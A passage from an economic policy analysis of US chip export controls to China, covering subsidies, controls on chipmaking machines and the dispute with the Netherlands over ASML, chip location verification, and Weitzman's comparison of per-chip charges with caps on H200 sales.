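In 1969 Bhagwati and T. N. Srinivasan extended the idea to non-economic objectives, such as self-sufficiency or military strength, which a government may want even if they make the country poorer. The cheapest way to raise production of a good is to subsidise its production, and the cheapest way to reduce trade in it is to restrict trade. A trade restriction is therefore the right tool only if the goal is to reduce trade itself.

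An export limit is sometimes well matched to its goal. Bown considers a case in which the United States is a large supplier of chipmaking machines, and the machines cause harm only when somebody sells them abroad. An export limit then acts on the problem at its source. If the harm is large enough, the best limit may be a complete ban.

Without the security threat, the same limit looks much worse. It keeps more machines at home, which lowers their price for American chipmakers, but American machine makers lose more than the chipmakers gain. Foreign chipmakers also pay more. A government might still choose this policy because it wants to favour chipmakers over machine makers, or because its chipmakers' cost per chip falls as they produce more. Economists call it a beggar-thy-neighbour policy, since other countries bear part of the cost.

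By this logic, a licence is a good tool for keeping American chips out of China but a poor one for commercial aims. It can reserve chips for American buyers only by taking them from other buyers, and help exporters only by removing an obstacle that the licensing system created.

Bown's analysis also helps explain why allies distrust export controls. They often can't see the intelligence behind an American security claim, and they know that a restriction could benefit American companies at their expense. Bown thinks the first Trump administration made allies more suspicious when it imposed steel tariffs on them in 2018 in the name of national security.

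Washington has no single instrument that acts directly on China's total compute. A licence covers legal sales, but Chinese factories and smugglers supply chips too. The more precisely officials say what they want, the easier it is to find a direct instrument:

| What officials want | Most direct instrument |
|---|---|
| Fewer legal chip sales to China | Export licences |
| Less chip production in China | Controls on chipmaking machines |
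| Less smuggling | Location checks and investigators |
| More chip production at home | Factory subsidies |
| More research at home | Research subsidies |
| More foreign users of American chips | Export promotion in friendly countries |

### Paying for factories and research

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for chip factories in the United States and $11 billion for research. It also gave companies a tax credit worth 25% of their investment in such factories, which Congress raised to 35% in July 2025. For a $20 billion factory, the credit could be worth $7 billion. Only projects that begin construction by the end of 2026 qualify.

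Subsidies are the clearest example of an independent instrument, because they add to American capacity without sending any chips to China. But a factory takes years to build, so subsidies don't help American companies that are waiting for chips now. They also have to go to whichever part of the industry is the bottleneck, which may be memory or packaging instead of processors.

The case for subsidising research directly is stronger still. If officials worry that lost Chinese sales will reduce research, the government could pay for the research and keep whatever controls it thinks security requires. Even in ITIF's extreme case of a complete break in trade, replacing the lost research would cost $13.6 billion a year, about a third of what the CHIPS Act provided for factories.

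The risk is that companies will use grants for research they would have done anyway. Nvidia probably would, because it has plenty of cash. A grant is more likely to lead to additional research at a small supplier that has lost its Chinese customers and can't borrow.

### Selling to friendly countries

President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program in July 2025. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, models and software for foreign buyers, and agencies such as the Export-Import Bank can help finance them. The deals must meet American security requirements. The programme serves the goal of spreading American standards, and does so without selling anything to China.

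That is roughly how the 2014 satellite reforms worked, with easier rules for close partners and strict ones for China. The drawbacks are different, though. If the government lends money to a foreign buyer who can't repay it, taxpayers bear the loss. In a shortage, a chip sold to a data centre in a friendly country displaces an American order, just as one sold to Shanghai would. As long as Nvidia can sell everything it makes, export promotion changes who gets its chips but adds little to its revenue.

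Faster licensing might be a cheaper way to help exporters than loans for data centres. Even sales to close allies have faced long waits, and hiring more licensing officers would cost very little by comparison.

### Chipmaking machines and the countries that supply them

Controls on chipmaking machines can limit China's ability to make its own chips, which chip licences can't do. In the hypothetical contest between the United States and a rival, American officials could meet all their limits only when the capacity of the rival's factories was fixed. Machine controls are the main way to keep that capacity low.

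The MATCH Act, one of the three chip bills attached to the annual defence bill, would tighten them. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026) reports that it covers immersion deep-ultraviolet machines, which print circuits by shining light through a thin layer of water. SMIC used these older ASML machines to make advanced chips. The bill also covers support for machines already in China, and gives allies 150 days to align their own controls.

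A ban on sales does not affect the machines China already has, but a ban on support would. Suppose China has 100 machines, and 10% of those without the maker's support break down for good each year. After three years, all 100 would still be running under a sales ban alone, compared with 73 if support were banned too. Negotiators have softened this part of the bill. Faisal reports that companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, but would not be banned from doing so.

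Much of the cost would fall on the Netherlands. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. According to Faisal, the company expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that the Dutch government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners. The government is also fighting the bill in Brussels, according to DutchReview's *Dutch cabinet goes all in to block US law that threatens ASML*.

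An ally's willingness to restrict exports depends on what other suppliers do. Nikon of Japan also makes immersion machines, so if only the Netherlands stopped selling them, Nikon could take some of the orders. Washington could try to force both countries to comply by claiming authority over any machine that contains American technology. An earlier proposal of this kind would have made TSMC choose between using American machines and selling to Huawei. Bown describes the risk that a company in that position would replace the American machines.

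South Korea and Taiwan control other bottlenecks. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that only three companies make high-bandwidth memory and that TSMC dominates the packaging for leading AI chips. Two of the three, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. A shortage of this memory seems to be Huawei's main constraint at the moment, so South Korea's cooperation could matter more than the Netherlands' over the next year or two. But both South Korean companies have large memory factories in China, which gives their government a reason to avoid a quarrel with Beijing.

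The United States makes exceptions too. According to CEPA, a think tank that studies transatlantic policy, the White House granted TSMC a licence in early 2026 to ship American chipmaking tools to its factories in China. Blocking the shipments would have hurt American toolmakers and the many industries that depend on Chinese-made chips.

No organisation is well suited to settling these differences. CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, had 42 members by 2020, including Russia. It works by consensus and aims to limit the spread of weapons generally, so Bown expects controls on one particular country to require separate deals with the main suppliers. The 2018 export control act asks officials to seek wider agreement when they restrict an emerging technology. If Wassenaar or a similar group hasn't adopted the control after three years, officials may reconsider whether security justifies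 keeping it.

Such deals are easier when only four or five governments have to agree, but each has its own targets. The Netherlands wants ASML to prosper and wants to decide for itself what Dutch companies may sell. Washington therefore can't set a joint rule by itself, as it can a tax rate, and has to offer the other governments something in return for agreeing to one.

### Checking where chips are

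Chip controls depend on officials being able to find out where a chip went and who is using it. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the controls themselves provide no way to do this.

The Chip Security Act would fill part of that gap. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism that shows whether exported chips have gone somewhere forbidden (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Commerce could choose among several mechanisms, including periodic inspections and a location signal from the chip.

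These options differ widely in strength. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes another, a statement from the company, which would add little to the certifications that exporters already sign. Rehman, who is not a lawyer, makes the good point that periodic inspections give owners time to move incriminating equipment, and argues for random ones.

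The signal relies on the speed of light. In optical fibre, a message covers about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If a server in Singapore queries a chip and gets an answer within two thousandths of a second, the chip can be at most about 200 kilometres away, so it isn't in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. The owner can delay the answer to make a chip seem farther away but can't make it seem much closer.

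Georgetown's CSET puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell apart two nearby data centres. Location verification also doesn't identify who is renting the chip, so the Chip Security Act would do little about remote access.

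In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking. Newsroom America reports that Nvidia put nothing in writing, so the evidence for that conversation is Foster's account.

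Nvidia's later actions make the account more believable. On 30 November it announced that it would require "neoclouds" (smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI) outside the United States to use its tracking software, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The software measures signal delays and already covers more than 100,000 processors, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That number is small compared with the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will begin.

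More ambitious mechanisms are years away. A tamper-resistant meter that counts a chip's calculations could help show whether someone was training a large model. Ansari cites an estimate that the meter would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Chips with such meters would therefore not be common until the early 2030s.

Simple location checks could still help with both exports and security, two goals that usually conflict. Suppose 10% of the chips sold to a certain country end up in China. If officials will accept 100,000 diverted chips, they can license 1 million. If location checks cut the share to 2%, they can license 5 million with the same number diverted. Exporters would pay for the checks, and some foreign customers would dislike having an American company monitor their data centres.

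### A charge or a limit on numbers

The January 2026 rule caps the number of H200s that companies can sell to China, and the tariff adds a charge to each one. Economists often prefer charges to caps, because a charge lets sales adjust to demand. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman worked out when that preference is justified.

Suppose, with invented figures, that Chinese buyers would pay $20,000 above cost for the first chip, and that this amount falls by $10,000 for every million sold. A charge of $10,000 a chip would lead them to buy a million. But officials are unsure of demand, and buyers may be willing to pay $5,000 more or $5,000 less for every chip. Sales under the charge would then be either 1.5 million or 500,000, while a cap of a million would keep sales at a million in both cases.

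Weitzman's formula for the average advantage of the charge is

σ²(c − k) / 2c²

Here σ² is the variance of demand, c is how fast the value of an extra sale falls as sales rise, and k is how fast the harm from an extra chip rises. With money measured in thousands of dollars and chips in millions, σ² is 25 and c is 10. If every chip does the same $10,000 of harm, k is zero and the charge is better by $1.25 billion a year. If the harm from an extra chip is $10,000 at one million sales and rises by $40,000 with each further million, k is 40 and the cap is better by $3.75 billion a year.

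The formula includes the buyers' gains as well as the sellers'. If the government auctioned permits under the cap and so collected their full value, an American official who gave no weight to Chinese buyers' gains would see no advantage in the charge, even in the first case. The usual argument for charges is therefore weaker when the buyers are in a rival country.

The choice between a charge and a limit on the number of chips depends on which version of the goal officials are pursuing. If each chip adds a little to a large Chinese total, the harm per chip is fairly constant and a charge may be reasonable. If officials want to keep China below a certain level, such as the compute needed for a leading training run, the harm rises sharply at that level and they need a limit. A charge can't guarantee that China stays below it, because the Chinese government may decide to pay. A 25% charge on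 a million $25,000 chips comes to $6.25 billion, less than half of the $15 billion in Chinese subsidies that the Institute for Progress assumed in its scenarios.

Critics also argue that a 25% charge is far too small to make smuggling unprofitable. At the resale prices Epoch AI reports, a smuggled $25,000 chip may sell in China for $12,500 to $25,000 more than it costs elsewhere. The charge on a legal chip is only $6,250, so the critics are right that most of the gap remains.

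But a larger charge would not close it, because smugglers don't pay the charge. Their profit depends on the price in China, which falls only if more chips arrive or buyers want fewer. If both governments allowed unlimited H200 sales at $31,250, few buyers would pay a smuggler $40,000 for one, but unlimited sales would also remove the limit on China's compute. Smuggling is profitable because chips are scarce in China, and that scarcity is the purpose of the controls. Cutting the profit while keeping chips scarce requires investigators and location checks.

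Trade law further complicates the choice. Bown explains that World Trade Organization rules discourage export quotas and broadly permit export taxes, though they make an exception for security. The US Constitution, however, bans export taxes but not quotas.

### How new instruments affect the old ones

Instruments that serve different goals can still interfere with each other. For example, a subsidy that helped Americans buy more H200s would also raise the cap on sales to China, because the cap rises with American purchases.

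Machine controls have side effects too. American toolmakers also sell to China, so a stricter ban would reduce their revenue and perhaps their research, which would give Congress a reason to offer more subsidies. Successful machine controls would also make each chip sold to China a larger addition relative to its own production. If China makes a million H200-equivalents a year, importing 500,000 raises its supply by half. If machine controls hold its production to 250,000, the same imports triple its supply.

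When a government loses one instrument, it can end up using the others for more goals. In early 2026 the Supreme Court limited the president's power to impose certain tariffs. CEPA suggests that export controls could therefore become one of the administration's most important sources of leverage. If so, the administration would rely more on export licences for bargaining, in addition to their other uses.

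A single office could in principle account for all these effects, but in practice Congress funds subsidies, the president sets some tariffs, BIS issues licences and foreign governments decide what their companies may sell. Mundell found that when control is divided in this way, assigning instruments to the wrong goals can make things worse. Even with a perfect assignment, officials would still have to decide how much to spend and which goal to compromise on when they can't meet them all.

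### Who ranks the goals

CEPA argues that the White House believes it can shape China's technological rise but not stop it, while Congress still considers denying China the technology both feasible and necessary. Their recent choices fit this account, since the administration is licensing H200 exports and Congress is moving to ban exports of anything better.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would write part of Congress's ranking into law. It would temporarily ban Blackwell sales and, Faisal reports, give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It also covers Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad. Senator Warren summarised the three bills as "Don't send chips to China, don't send equipment to make those chips", plus a tag on every chip that leaves the country.

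Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, reports that both companies lobbied the administration in September to remove or soften the provisions. Lobbying backed by the White House had helped defeat the GAIN AI Act a year earlier. This time, Senator Banks accused Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang of spending $5 million to fight him and now claiming to support him. Huang said he didn't recall the comment Banks attributed to him.

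Voters seem closer to Congress. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) describes a Reagan Institute survey that asked Americans what chip trade policy should prioritize. Sixty-four percent chose preventing China from gaining a military advantage in AI, while 24% chose letting American companies sell their technology abroad. A smaller majority, 57% to 36%, supported strict limits on sales of the most advanced chips to China.

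By 9 December all three bills were in the negotiated defence bill, which still needed final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish report that relays the South China Morning Post and Bloomberg. The defence bill is hard to veto because a president who disliked only the chip provisions would have to reject everything else in it too. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also provides for submarines, destroyers and fighter jets, and covers water projects and forests.

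If the bill becomes law, the White House will still have considerable freedom over the H200 and weaker chips. Congress has long had a similar power to block foreign arms sales, but it has to pass a resolution that the president can veto, and presidents have vetoed such resolutions. Unless two thirds of each chamber objected to a particular chip sale, the president could probably let it go ahead.
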